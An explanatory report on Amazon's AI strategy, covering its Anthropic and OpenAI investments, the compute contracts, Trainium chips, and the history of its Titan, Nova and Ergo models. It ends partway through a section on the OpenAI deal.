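# Amazon's AI strategy, its April 2026 Anthropic deal and the market reaction

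## How cloud companies and AI developers exchange money and computing

On 20 April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more. The same day, Amazon announced that Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over the next ten years. Two months earlier Amazon had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in Anthropic's rival OpenAI.

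### What Amazon Web Services sells

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out computing and software over the internet, so customers don't have to buy and house their own machines. Amazon's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), lists computing, storage, databases, analytics and AI among AWS's services, and start-ups, government agencies and large companies among its customers. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS brought in $46.0 billion of Amazon's $201.9 billion in sales (less than a quarter) and $17.8 billion of its $28.1 billion in operating income (more than 60 percent), Amazon (2026) reported.

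AWS can earn money from AI without owning a good model. The simplest way is to rent out chips through a service called EC2 (Elastic Compute Cloud). The customer runs its own model and software on AWS's machines, and the bill depends on how many machines it rents and for how long, regardless of how good the model is.

Bedrock, another AWS service, sells access to finished models from several developers. A company that wants software to summarize its contracts can send the text to a model already running in Amazon's data centers, without managing any chips itself. It pays for the answer, usually by the token (a word or a fragment of one). *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, thinks Bedrock could grow as large as EC2. Jassy expects most customers to use several models, because some are better at coding and others are faster or cheaper.

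An AI developer pays for researchers and for training, the long computation in which a model learns from data. It owns the resulting model and can sell it wherever it likes. Running the trained model for users, called inference, requires chips for as long as people use it.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both developers of this kind. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, founded Anthropic in 2021 with a team of former OpenAI researchers, according to Converge Digest. It is a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". (An S-1 is the registration document that a company files with the US securities regulator before an initial public offering, or IPO, its first sale of shares to the public.)

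OpenAI is older and better known than Anthropic. Its chatbot, ChatGPT, came out in November 2022. It reached 100 million users in two months and had more than 900 million weekly users by April 2026, according to Jassy's letter to Amazon shareholders that month. Jassy put annualized revenue at both developers at close to $30 billion.

Anthropic rents chips from AWS and also sells Claude through Bedrock, where customers can choose OpenAI's models instead. Under the April deal, AWS customers can also use the Claude Platform, Anthropic's own developer service, through their AWS accounts. Anthropic sells Claude on Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well.

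### Why Amazon designs its own chips

Developers have done nearly all AI work so far on Nvidia chips, which Amazon buys in large numbers. Amazon also designs two chip families of its own. Trainium, which comes in numbered generations, handles both AI training and inference. Graviton is a general-purpose processor for the ordinary software that surrounds a model, such as databases, websites and the tools an AI agent uses.

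Cloud companies design their own chips mostly to save money. A company that buys from Nvidia pays Nvidia's profit margin on every chip, and at Amazon's volumes that margin can add up to many times the expense of a design team. Jassy wrote in the April letter that Trainium2 gave about 30 percent more performance for the money than comparable graphics chips, the type Nvidia sells. He expected Trainium, at scale, to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars a year in capital expenditure (money spent on lasting assets, here mostly data centers and chips) and to add several percentage points to the operating margin on inference.

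These figures come from Amazon, the seller, and the savings were a forecast. Trainium2 had largely sold out, which is somewhat better evidence because it shows that customers will use the chip. But AWS was short of all kinds of capacity at the time, and Anthropic alone was using more than a million Trainium2 chips, so the sales are limited evidence of how the wider market rates Trainium against Nvidia.

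A leading AI developer that uses Trainium is worth more to Amazon than the fees it pays, because it also helps Amazon improve the chip. Engineers have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips to run on Trainium and find out where the hardware is slow. Anthropic's engineers do this with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design unit, and the two teams talk almost daily. Amazon uses what they learn to design later generations of the chip.

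### Why developers buy computing by the gigawatt

A gigawatt is a billion watts. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that this is about Seattle's average electricity use, and Quartz (2026) compared it to the output of a large nuclear power plant. The industry measures computing capacity in units of power because chips change with every generation, while the power supply limits how many chips a site can run. One cabinet of 72 Nvidia chips draws more than 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes, so a gigawatt can power fewer than 10,000 such cabinets.

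Developers want this much computing partly because the amount used to train the leading models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, a research group. They keep paying for more because it has fairly predictably produced more capable models. Anthropic expects that training a single leading model will soon take gigawatts of power. It has an interest in seeing more power plants built, but it has also signed contracts that would be ruinous if this forecast were wrong.

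AI developers also need chips to serve their users. In its April announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that growth in demand had hurt Claude's reliability, especially at peak hours. A developer short of chips has to slow its service or turn customers away, and it can't use the capacity that serves customers to train its next model.

Computing capacity can't be bought at short notice. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, takes around two years to build and costs $32 billion, including equipment. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of server power typically requires $44 billion in capital, including $30 billion for computer hardware. AWS pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for them. By October 2026, Jassy had planned Amazon's capital expenditure for the next eight to ten quarters and could see large capacity deals into 2029.

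A cloud company is reluctant to invest $44 billion based on a guess about demand, so it first asks the AI developer to sign a contract committing to buy computing capacity. The developer signs because it would otherwise have to wait for capacity behind competitors that had signed.

AI developers that commit to computing capacity early have to pay for it even if the growth they expect doesn't come. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) uses figures from Anthropic's S-1 to show that the company spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55 percent of its revenue a year later. The share fell because revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity Anthropic had committed to in advance. If revenue had stalled, the same commitments would have increased its losses.

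### An invented deal, step by step

Take an invented cloud company, Harbor, and an invented model developer, Finch.

Harbor first lends Finch $10 billion through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. Amazon's early investments in Anthropic took this form, according to Amazon's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). Harbor's note converts within months at a pre-money valuation of $90 billion, which is Finch's value before the new investment. Adding Harbor's $10 billion gives a post-money valuation of $100 billion, so Harbor now owns a tenth of Finch. Until the note converts, Harbor is a lender, and its claim comes before the shareholders' if Finch fails. Afterwards Harbor is a shareholder, and its stake rises or falls with Finch's value.

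Harbor holds non-voting shares, which carry a claim on Finch's value but generally no vote. Anthropic has a similar class of stock, held mainly by business partners, and those shares generally become voting shares when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Finch benefits because it gets a rich investor that cannot outvote its founders, and because other cloud companies have less reason to fear that a competitor runs Finch.

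Next, Finch orders one gigawatt of capacity from Harbor, at $10 billion a year once all of it is running. The contract lasts ten years and includes a minimum commitment of $80 billion, which Finch must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft contain similar minimums, which apply "regardless of actual usage".

On the day of signing, Harbor's backlog, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned, rises by $80 billion. Amazon's backlog, most of it at AWS, was about $364 billion at the end of March 2026, on long-term contracts with an average of 5.5 years left to run.

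Harbor then builds. Half the gigawatt opens after one year and the rest after three, at a total cost of $40 billion, and Finch pays only for what has opened. In billions of dollars:

| Year | Harbor spends on building | Finch pays Harbor | Harbor's free cash flow from the deal | Backlog at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | −20 | 80 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | −5 | 75 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | −5 | 70 |
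| 4 to 10, each year | 0 | 10 | +10 | falls by 10 a year, to 0 |

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. In the twelve months to June 2026, Amazon (2026) took in $161.4 billion from operations, spent $173.0 billion on property and equipment and got $4.0 billion back from sales and incentives. That left free cash flow of minus $7.6 billion, although the company was very profitable. A fast-growing cloud business can have negative free cash flow for years because it keeps paying for new data centers before the previous ones have earned back their cost.

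Harbor gets its $40 billion back at the end of year six. The table leaves out electricity, staff and taxes, so the true date is later, and by then the oldest chips are close to worn out. Amazon expects its chips and servers to last five to six years, and a building to last thirty or more. Harbor's profit depends heavily on how long the chips last. Epoch AI estimates the full cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center at about $8.5 billion a year, with the construction cost spread over the life of the equipment. The estimate rises to about $13 billion if the computer hardware lasts only three years, and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Finch's payments of $10 billion a year would leave Harbor with a profit on the central estimate and a heavy loss on the three-year one.

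The table leaves out Harbor's original $10 billion investment because free cash flow, as Amazon calculates it, subtracts purchases of property and equipment but not purchases of another company's shares. If Finch uses that $10 billion to pay Harbor in years two and three, Harbor only gets its own money back, but its revenue and free cash flow for those years are each $10 billion higher than they would have been without the payments. Critics use the term "circular financing" for deals in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends heavily with it. Harbor's money accounts for less of the deal over time, because the other $70 billion has to come from Finch's customers or other investors.

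Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In December of year three, Finch takes in $2 billion from selling AI, so it announces run-rate revenue of $24 billion. Amazon uses quarterly revenue for AWS, and the $184 billion run rate it reported in October 2026 is four times $46.0 billion. For a company growing quickly, the run rate is more informative than last year's sales, but it is a projection. Finch may have taken in half of the $24 billion over the past twelve months, and its December sales may not continue. Anthropic's run-rate revenue went from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April 2026, so there is a large difference between its run rate and its revenue over the past year.

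New investors now put $20 billion into Finch at a pre-money valuation of $300 billion, for a post-money valuation of $320 billion. Harbor buys nothing in this round, so its share of the company falls from 10 percent to about 9.4 percent. That share is worth $30 billion, three times what Harbor paid. Harbor raises the value of the stake in its accounts and records a fair-value gain of $20 billion, which goes into its reported profit for the period. Because Harbor has not sold any of the stake, the gain gives it no cash to pay builders.

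If Finch's customers leave, Harbor loses in several ways at once. The minimum commitment gives Harbor a legal right to the money, but, as Zinner points out about Anthropic's contracts, that right doesn't guarantee that the developer will have the cash when payment is due. The loss of customers that stops the payments also lowers the value of the shares. Harbor still has its data centers, but it has to find another tenant for a gigawatt of aging chips, quite possibly while other developers are cutting back too.

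## 2023 to 2025: Amazon's own models and its first $8 billion in Anthropic

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Amazon had a very large cloud business and a voice assistant, Alexa, but no chatbot that could compete. Over the next three years it released two families of its own language models, but neither caught up with the leading models. It also invested $8 billion in Anthropic and came to use Anthropic's Claude models in its own products.

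### Titan and the slow rebuilding of Alexa

Amazon announced Titan, its first family of general-purpose models for AWS customers, in April 2023, together with Bedrock. The early Titan models wrote and summarized text, or turned text into numbers that a search program can compare. An image generator followed in November. Bedrock also offered Claude from the start, so Titan competed with Anthropic's models on Amazon's own service.

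Jassy played down the race for chatbots. In July 2023 he called generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, "one of the biggest technical transformations of our lifetimes". But he also spoke of a "hype cycle" and said Amazon was starting a "substance cycle" (Confino, 2023, *Andy Jassy dismisses Microsoft and Google A.I. ‘hype cycle’*). Ten months later Davies (2024) interviewed Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, for Euronews and wrote in passing that Amazon had no large language model to compete with OpenAI or Google, although Titan had been public for more than a year.

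Alexa was in more trouble. In 2023 Amazon put Rohit Prasad, Alexa's head scientist, in charge of a new group for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people at most mental work. Former Alexa executives led almost all of the group, and part of its task was to build a language model that could revive the assistant, according to *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy announces departure of AI exec Rohit Prasad* (Goldman, 2025).

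Amazon announced the new Alexa in September 2023 and still had not released it in December 2024. Fortune (2024) attributed the delays to problems ranging from how Amazon had organized the work to latency, the time the assistant takes to respond. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and the wait bothers someone who has asked for the lights to go off more than someone reading a screen. More than a dozen people who had worked on Alexa also told Fortune that the group lacked adequate data.

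Amazon presented the assistant, now called Alexa+, in February 2025, 17 months after the first announcement. Amazon had set up the AGI group partly to give Alexa a competitive model, but Claude still answers some of the assistant's queries, as Goldman noted.

### Nova and the case for cheap, adaptable models

Amazon introduced a new family of models, Nova, in December 2024. *Competitive Performance, Competitive Prices* lists three models that handle both text and images (Premier, Pro and Lite), a text-only model (Micro), an image generator (Canvas) and a video generator (Reel). Premier, the most capable, was due in early 2025.

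By this time Amazon had already committed the full $8 billion to Anthropic, so a reporter asked Prasad why it hadn't had Anthropic build the new models. Prasad told Fortune (2024) that Amazon had urgent internal needs that Anthropic, to his knowledge, didn't serve, such as generating video. Amazon's advertising business wanted to make video, and Prime Video wanted a model that could recap a season of a series from its footage. This is a decent reason for building Reel, but it doesn't explain the text models, which overlapped with Claude.

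Amazon's better argument for its Nova models was price. Many jobs, such as sorting customer emails, don't need the most capable model, and a company that processes millions of emails will notice a small difference in the cost of each. Amazon made this argument again when it launched the second generation, Nova 2, at AWS's annual re:Invent conference in December 2025. Nova 2 Pro cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

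Artificial Analysis, an outside firm that tests AI models, spent about $662 running its tests on Nova 2 Pro, $817 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $1,201 on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, as The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price* reported. Amazon's model was therefore 19 percent cheaper to test than Claude and 45 percent cheaper than Gemini. The saving against Claude was smaller than the list prices suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and the same number of tokens would have cost at least a third less with Nova, so Nova must have used more tokens on the same tests. Nova gained 30 points on the firm's index, which put it close to but still behind the leading models.

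Amazon's other selling point was customization. Companies usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model a little longer on their own examples. A model fine-tuned heavily on insurance claims, for example, can get worse at other tasks. Nova Forge, a service Amazon launched alongside Nova 2, gives customers copies of Nova saved at earlier stages of training. Customers continue the training from there on a mix of their own data and Amazon's, so the model learns the specialized and general material together.

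AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said customers kept asking for "a frontier agent or a frontier model that actually just understands my data". Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) listed Booking.com, Reddit and Sony among the first users. Reddit built a model for moderating posts, and its chief technology officer, Chris Slowe, said it better reflected the site's particular dynamics. A launch customer's praise is weak evidence of quality, but Reddit's use is plausible because a general model is unlikely to reflect what each community tolerates.

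### Did anybody notice?

At the Nova 2 launch, Amazon said tens of thousands of companies were using Nova, and by October 2026 it put the number at more than 50,000 customers. About twice as many, more than 100,000, were running Claude on AWS in April 2026, although Amazon was well placed to steer them to Nova. These counts don't measure spending, and a company that briefly tried a model may count the same as one that runs its call center on it.

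Amazon itself used Claude heavily. It said Claude helps power products including its call-center software (Connect), coding tool (Kiro) and workplace assistant (Quick). Its engineers could build with Claude across the company's businesses. In February 2026 Amazon also arranged for OpenAI to customize models for its products.

Axios wrote in late 2025 that AWS was often missing from conversations about the best AI and had no flagship model directly comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Axios thought this affected the cloud business. Many chief information officers treated Microsoft as the default cloud for AI, partly because of its partnership with OpenAI. AWS had grown 20 percent in the latest quarter, compared with 34 percent for Google Cloud and 40 percent for Microsoft's Azure. AWS was the largest of the three, and a large business finds it harder to grow by a given percentage,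 so the lack of a flagship model can explain only part of the difference.

Peter DeSantis, the executive responsible for Amazon's models, told CNBC in June 2026 that they "haven't been at the very frontier" for the largest and most demanding work, according to The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic*. He hoped that Amazon would be mentioned among the makers of leading models within a year. So the common view in April 2026, that Amazon's models had drawn little buzz, was right about their reputation and their capability at the top end, but it understated their usefulness as cheap tools for routine work.

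### New leaders and fewer models

DeSantis had taken over six months before that interview. On 17 December 2025, about two weeks after the Nova 2 launch, Jassy announced that Prasad would leave at the end of the year. DeSantis, who had long run AWS's infrastructure, took charge of a new organization that combined AI models, custom chips and quantum computing. Under him, Pieter Abbeel became head of research on frontier models, the most capable ones. Abbeel, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had joined Amazon in 2024 through a deal with his start-up Covariant.

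Jassy said he adopted the new structure because Amazon could gain by optimizing models, chips and cloud software together. DeSantis made the same argument in an interview published by Amazon, describing chips and models as technologies that reinforce each other. Chip designers who know what next year's model will need can plan for it, and model builders who know the chip can avoid operations it does slowly. Google has worked this way for years, and Anthropic was already giving Amazon's chip designers this kind of advice.

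More departures and cuts followed in 2026. David Luan, a former OpenAI researcher who ran Amazon's AGI Lab in San Francisco, left in February, and Amazon closed the lab in July, as PCWPlus' *Bezárta alig másfél éves AGI-laborját az Amazon* reported. Amazon had opened the lab at the end of 2024 to develop AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In 2026, the company also cut an undisclosed number of jobs in the wider AGI group. A spokesperson told Millward (2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*) that building large models was still one of the most important things Amazon was working on, and that it was "sharpening our focus".

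Days later, in late July, Business Insider reported that Amazon had stopped active development of Nova Premier, Nova 2 Omni, Canvas and Reel. Some staff called the models' new status "KTLO", for "keep the lights on", according to Constantin's *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (2026). AWS had set end-of-life dates of 14 September 2026 for Premier and 30 September for Canvas and Reel, but none for Omni, according to eWEEK's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026). Less than two years earlier, Prasad had used models like Reel, a video generator, to justify an in-house program.

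The products Amazon kept reflect better on its strategy, since most of them fit the case for low cost and customization. Amazon kept developing Nova 2 Lite, a cheap model for everyday work, and Sonic, a speech model. It also kept Forge and Nova Act, a service for automating work in a web browser. It dropped the products meant to cover every medium or match the leaders, and gave the resources to Abbeel's team for one new model.

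### Ergo and where Amazon's models stand in late 2026

That team released its model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Ergo is large, with 1.1 trillion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), and Amazon built it for software engineering and work as an agent. It is an open-weight model, which means that Amazon publishes the parameters and customers can run Ergo on their own hardware or retrain it. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the parameters of their leading models.

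Amazon (2026) published an unusually full set of results with the release, including many comparisons that Ergo lost. The table compares Ergo with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese open-weight model in the set, and with the current closed models from Anthropic (Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2) and OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra). Higher scores are better.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
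|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's own software tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 | 80.8 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own long tasks) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 | 44.9 |
| DeepSWE (software) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 71.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (software) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3 | 69.9 | 65.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 70.2 | 67.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 76.4 | 68.5 |

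On two of these tests, DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA, Ergo matches the best closed models or slightly beats some of them. The AutomationBench scores are more convincing than Amazon's own runs because they come from an independent leaderboard. Ergo falls behind when the work is longer or harder. Fable 5.2 scores more than three times as high as Ergo on Ultra Long Horizon, and the ratio is about the same on the science test.

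Ergo's clear wins over Kimi are on Amazon's private tests, which are built from tasks in its own businesses. Amazon considers these tests the most objective measure because it kept their data out of Ergo's training. That guards against memorized answers, but Amazon's team still has the advantage of knowing what kind of work the company does and building a model for it. On GDPval-AA, another test of professional work, Ergo came sixth among the eight open-weight models that Amazon compared.

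Amazon also argued, as it usually does, that its model was cheaper. Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 on the AI SWE tasks, against 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi. The speed is an advantage for an engineer waiting for the result, but a saving of 17 cents probably won't persuade many customers to switch.

Ergo did less well in an outside ranking published three days after its release. The Agent Arena Index placed it first among American open-weight models, fourth among all open ones and 32nd overall, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). It scored 1,108, four points ahead of the next American model.

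Still, Ergo got more attention than Titan or Nova had. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, counted it among the announcements that created the most buzz at re:Invent. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought it was appealing because it gives customers an open-weight model that isn't Chinese. He said it "keeps [Amazon] in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". This seems about right, since at the end of 2026 Amazon has a good open-weight model and some cheap specialized ones but still relies on other companies for the most capable models on Bedrock.

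### The first $8 billion

Amazon first invested in Anthropic in September 2023, the same month it announced the new Alexa. The money came in three rounds, all as convertible notes.

| Announced | Amount | How Amazon paid | What Anthropic agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $1.25 billion, with provision for up to $2.75 billion more | One convertible note | To make AWS its primary cloud provider for critical work, to use Amazon's AI chips, and to give AWS customers early access to ways of customizing Claude |
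| March 2024 | $2.75 billion | A second note, which completed the first $4 billion | The 2023 terms continued |
| November 2024 | $4 billion | Further notes, $1.3 billion at first and the rest in stages | To make AWS its primary training partner as well |

Amazon tied the investment to its chips from the first round. In 2023 Anthropic promised to build, train and run future models on Trainium and on Inferentia, an older Amazon chip for running finished models. The November 2024 agreement went further by making Amazon Anthropic's "primary training partner", the main supplier of the machines used to develop new models and not only a host for finished ones. An investor that mainly wanted a financial return would have had little reason to ask for that role.

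The notes also limited Amazon's role in Anthropic's management. Amazon stayed a minority investor and took no seat on the board. As Anthropic raised money from others, some of the notes converted into non-voting preferred stock. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) describes Amazon as holding both notes and stock by spring 2026. By then, the holding was worth many times the $8 billion Amazon had invested. Anthropic remained free to take money from Amazon's competitors, and Google committed up to $2 billion almost at once, in October 2023.

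### What the competition authorities concluded

Authorities in Britain and the United States both looked into whether Amazon could control Anthropic without buying it. If Anthropic could not operate without Amazon's chips and money, Amazon might influence which customers Anthropic served or which rival clouds could sell Claude.

In August 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a formal merger inquiry into the partnership, and it closed the case on 27 September. Under the rules of the time, the CMA could review a deal only if the target company had more than £70 million in UK turnover, or if the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of some product in the UK. It found that the partnership met neither test, so it did not decide whether the partnership harmed competition. By April 2026, Anthropic would have needed only about 0.3 percent of its run-rate revenue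 to come from the UK to pass the £70 million threshold.

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Amazon, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. The staff described contracts that gave the cloud companies consultation rights, and in some cases some control or exclusivity, and that required developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. They warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to switch clouds, leave other start-ups short of computing power, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about a competitor's technology and business.

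The FTC report was a study and accused nobody of breaking the law. Some of its concerns fit Amazon and Anthropic well, particularly the one about information, because Amazon builds models that compete with Claude and its chip engineers see how Anthropic trains. The concern about switching fits less well, because Anthropic sells Claude on all three of the largest clouds and uses several kinds of chip, which gives it more bargaining power than most start-ups of its size have had.

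### Project Rainier

The November 2024 agreement led to Project Rainier, a cluster of Trainium2 chips for Anthropic that Amazon announced the following month and put into service in October 2025. It has nearly half a million chips, and its main site is near New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon says it was the world's largest AI cluster when it launched.

Chip count is a rough measure of Rainier's size because chips differ in speed, but Rainier was enormous even allowing for that. On paper, one Trainium2 does about two thirds as many low-precision calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and newer Nvidia chips do several times as many.

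The hard part of Rainier is making the chips work together, and a chip that does well in laboratory tests can still be useless in a system this large. Rainier is built from machines that each contain 64 chips joined by fast direct links, and it takes more than 7,000 of these machines to reach the total. Engineers train a model by dividing the work among the chips. Each chip processes its share of the text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange these corrections, combine them and begin the next step. They repeat this a very large number of times, and at each step the fast chips wait for the slowest. A weak network link therefore leaves thousands of chips idle, and a single failed chip can stop the run until the software finds it and works around it.

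Anthropic uses Rainier to train new versions of Claude and to run existing ones for customers. By April 2026, Anthropic was using more than twice as many Trainium2 chips as Rainier had at launch.

### What Anthropic's engineers do for the chip

Anthropic's engineers program Trainium at a lower level than most customers do. They write their own kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Most developers use kernels from a library that the chipmaker supplies. Nvidia's library is part of CUDA, its programming software, and many thousands of developers have worked on it over the years. Trainium had no comparable library, so fast kernels had to be written for it. Anthropic has also contributed to Neuron, the software that Amazon supplies with the chip.

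Engineers also discover a chip's weaknesses by writing kernels for it. If the arithmetic units are idle half the time because they are waiting for numbers from memory, an engineer can rearrange the calculation to fetch less. If that isn't enough, the chip needs faster memory, which only Amazon's designers can provide, in a later generation. According to Amazon, the two teams discuss both this kind of low-level tuning and the basic architecture of future chips.

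In December 2025, Amazon introduced a machine built on its next-generation chip, Trainium3, with four times the speed and memory of its predecessor and 40 percent better energy efficiency, The Decoder reported. It is hard to judge how much Anthropic contributed to these gains. Chips usually improve from one generation to the next through better manufacturing alone, and neither company named a design change from the joint work in its April 2026 announcement. Amazon also decided that Trainium4 would support an Nvidia technology for linking chips, which lets customers combine the two companies' hardware. So Amazon doesn't expect every customer to leave Nvidia, even with Anthropic's help.

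### What an outside user could prove

Amazon could have learned a good deal about Trainium by testing it on Nova alone, but the results would not have convinced many people outside the company. Amazon can tell its own researchers which chips to use, so their use of Trainium is weak evidence that a developer with alternatives would choose it. Nova also trailed the leading models, and a potential customer could not tell whether the researchers, the data or the unfamiliar chip had held it back.

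Anthropic's work on Claude removed that doubt. A slow or unreliable cluster can delay a frontier developer by months, yet Anthropic put a large part of its work on Trainium and its models stayed among the best, whatever the chip's faults. Anthropic also showed that Trainium works for training, which is a harder test than running a finished model. Herrera notes that customers depend less on CUDA when they only run models, and Bedrock already does most of that work on Trainium.

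Anthropic's use of Trainium shows that the chip is good enough for frontier work at the price Anthropic pays, but not that it beats Nvidia's or Google's chips for a buyer who gets no investment with them. Anthropic had agreed to use Amazon's chips in return for an investment, and in 2024 and 2025 it needed both the money and the computing. In October 2025, days before Rainier went into service, Anthropic also announced that it would use up to a million of Google's AI chips. Six months later it still called AWS its primary training and cloud provider, but it has an explicit policy of spreading work over different hardware.

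Amazon's own practice supports this. No company has more reason to use only Trainium, yet Herrera reports that Amazon trained Ergo in its later stages on a mix of chips that included Trainium. At the same conference, Amazon boasted of hosting the largest clusters of Nvidia chips.

A second leading developer using Trainium would be better evidence for the chip than Anthropic using more of them. In mid-December 2025, the week Prasad's departure became public, The Information and Bloomberg reported that Amazon was in talks to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, and that OpenAI had agreed to use Trainium. Amazon had made the same exchange with Anthropic two years earlier. The figure for OpenAI soon grew to $50 billion.

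## February 2026: the investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI

Amazon's filings, reviewed by GeekWire, show that Amazon and OpenAI signed a nondisclosure agreement on 23 May 2023, four months before Amazon first invested in Anthropic. Little came of it for more than two years, largely because of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until early 2025 and then kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it any new computing order before going to another cloud company. The contract also barred OpenAI from developing products jointly with third parties.

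Microsoft gave up both restrictions in October 2025. In return, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI signed its first big contract with AWS less than a week later.

### The $38 billion contract of November 2025

On 3 November 2025 OpenAI committed to spend at least $38 billion with AWS over seven years, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Amazon strike 7-year, $38 billion deal* (2025). OpenAI was only buying computing, and Amazon bought no shares. OpenAI got access to hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, with an option to add tens of millions of ordinary processors. RTÉ's *OpenAI, Amazon strike $38 billion deal for ChatGPT maker to use AWS* reported that OpenAI started using AWS immediately and expected to have all the planned capacity by the end of 2026, with room to expand afterwards.

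Amazon's shares rose 4 percent after the announcement, according to Fortune (2025). But the contract did not benefit Trainium, because OpenAI had ordered Nvidia chips.

The two companies were soon discussing a much larger deal. Bloomberg's *Amazon in Talks to Invest $50 Billion in OpenAI, Expand Ties* (29 January 2026) reported that Amazon might supply as much as half of OpenAI's next funding round. OpenAI was also considering letting Amazon use OpenAI's models in its products and offer the models to its employees for work.

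### The agreement of 27 February 2026

Amazon and OpenAI announced the deal on 27 February. Amazon would invest $15 billion by the end of March and another $35 billion later if certain conditions were met. Its $50 billion was the largest part of a $110 billion round, in which Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank put in $30 billion each. The round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money and $840 billion with all of it included, so Amazon's full investment would buy just under 6 percent of the company.

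OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to the existing $38 billion contract. It committed to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, a mix of Trainium3 and Trainium4 chips (OpenAI, 2026). Amazon expected to start delivering Trainium4 in 2027.

The added $100 billion averages $12.5 billion a year. If all of it paid for the 2 gigawatts, AWS would receive $6.25 billion a year per gigawatt, less than the $8.5 billion that Epoch AI estimates it costs to own and run a one-gigawatt AI data center. Amazon could still avoid a loss, because the capacity will open in stages, so OpenAI won't be renting all of it for the full eight years, and because Trainium should cost Amazon less than Nvidia's chips. But the comparison suggests that Amazon needs Trainium to be as cheap as Jassy says it is.

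OpenAI's contract with Amazon also includes obligations related to the performance of AWS's chips, according to Amazon's quarterly report. Amazon has not published these terms, but OpenAI presumably has some remedy if Trainium underperforms.

Axios' *Amazon deal with OpenAI shakes up AI landscape* (2026) described the deal as a possible win for Amazon and a long-term risk for Nvidia, because a second leading developer, OpenAI, had committed to a competing chip. Nvidia was also investing $30 billion in OpenAI.

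Amazon's $50 billion equals 36 percent of the $138 billion that OpenAI had now committed to spend at AWS, so the deal was easy to criticize as circular financing. Andrew Ross Sorkin raised this criticism with Jassy and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in an interview on CNBC (2026). Altman conceded that the arrangement would be circular without new revenue from outside. But he argued that customers were paying fast-growing amounts for AI, and that companies invested in each other because they had to build the infrastructure before that revenue arrived.

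Jassy said the investment and the chip order were separate, and that OpenAI "wouldn't use Trainium if it wasn't compelling for them". He said Trainium delivers the same performance for 30 to 40 percent less. Altman's answer is better because it can be checked against OpenAI's sales. Jassy's would be more convincing if OpenAI had ordered 2 gigawatts of Trainium in November, when Amazon was offering no investment.

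### What AWS got to sell

Amazon also wanted OpenAI's products for its cloud customers. Jassy said in Amazon's announcement that many developers and companies were eager to run services on AWS that use OpenAI's models. The two companies planned to build the main new product, a "Stateful Runtime Environment", together and offer it through Bedrock.

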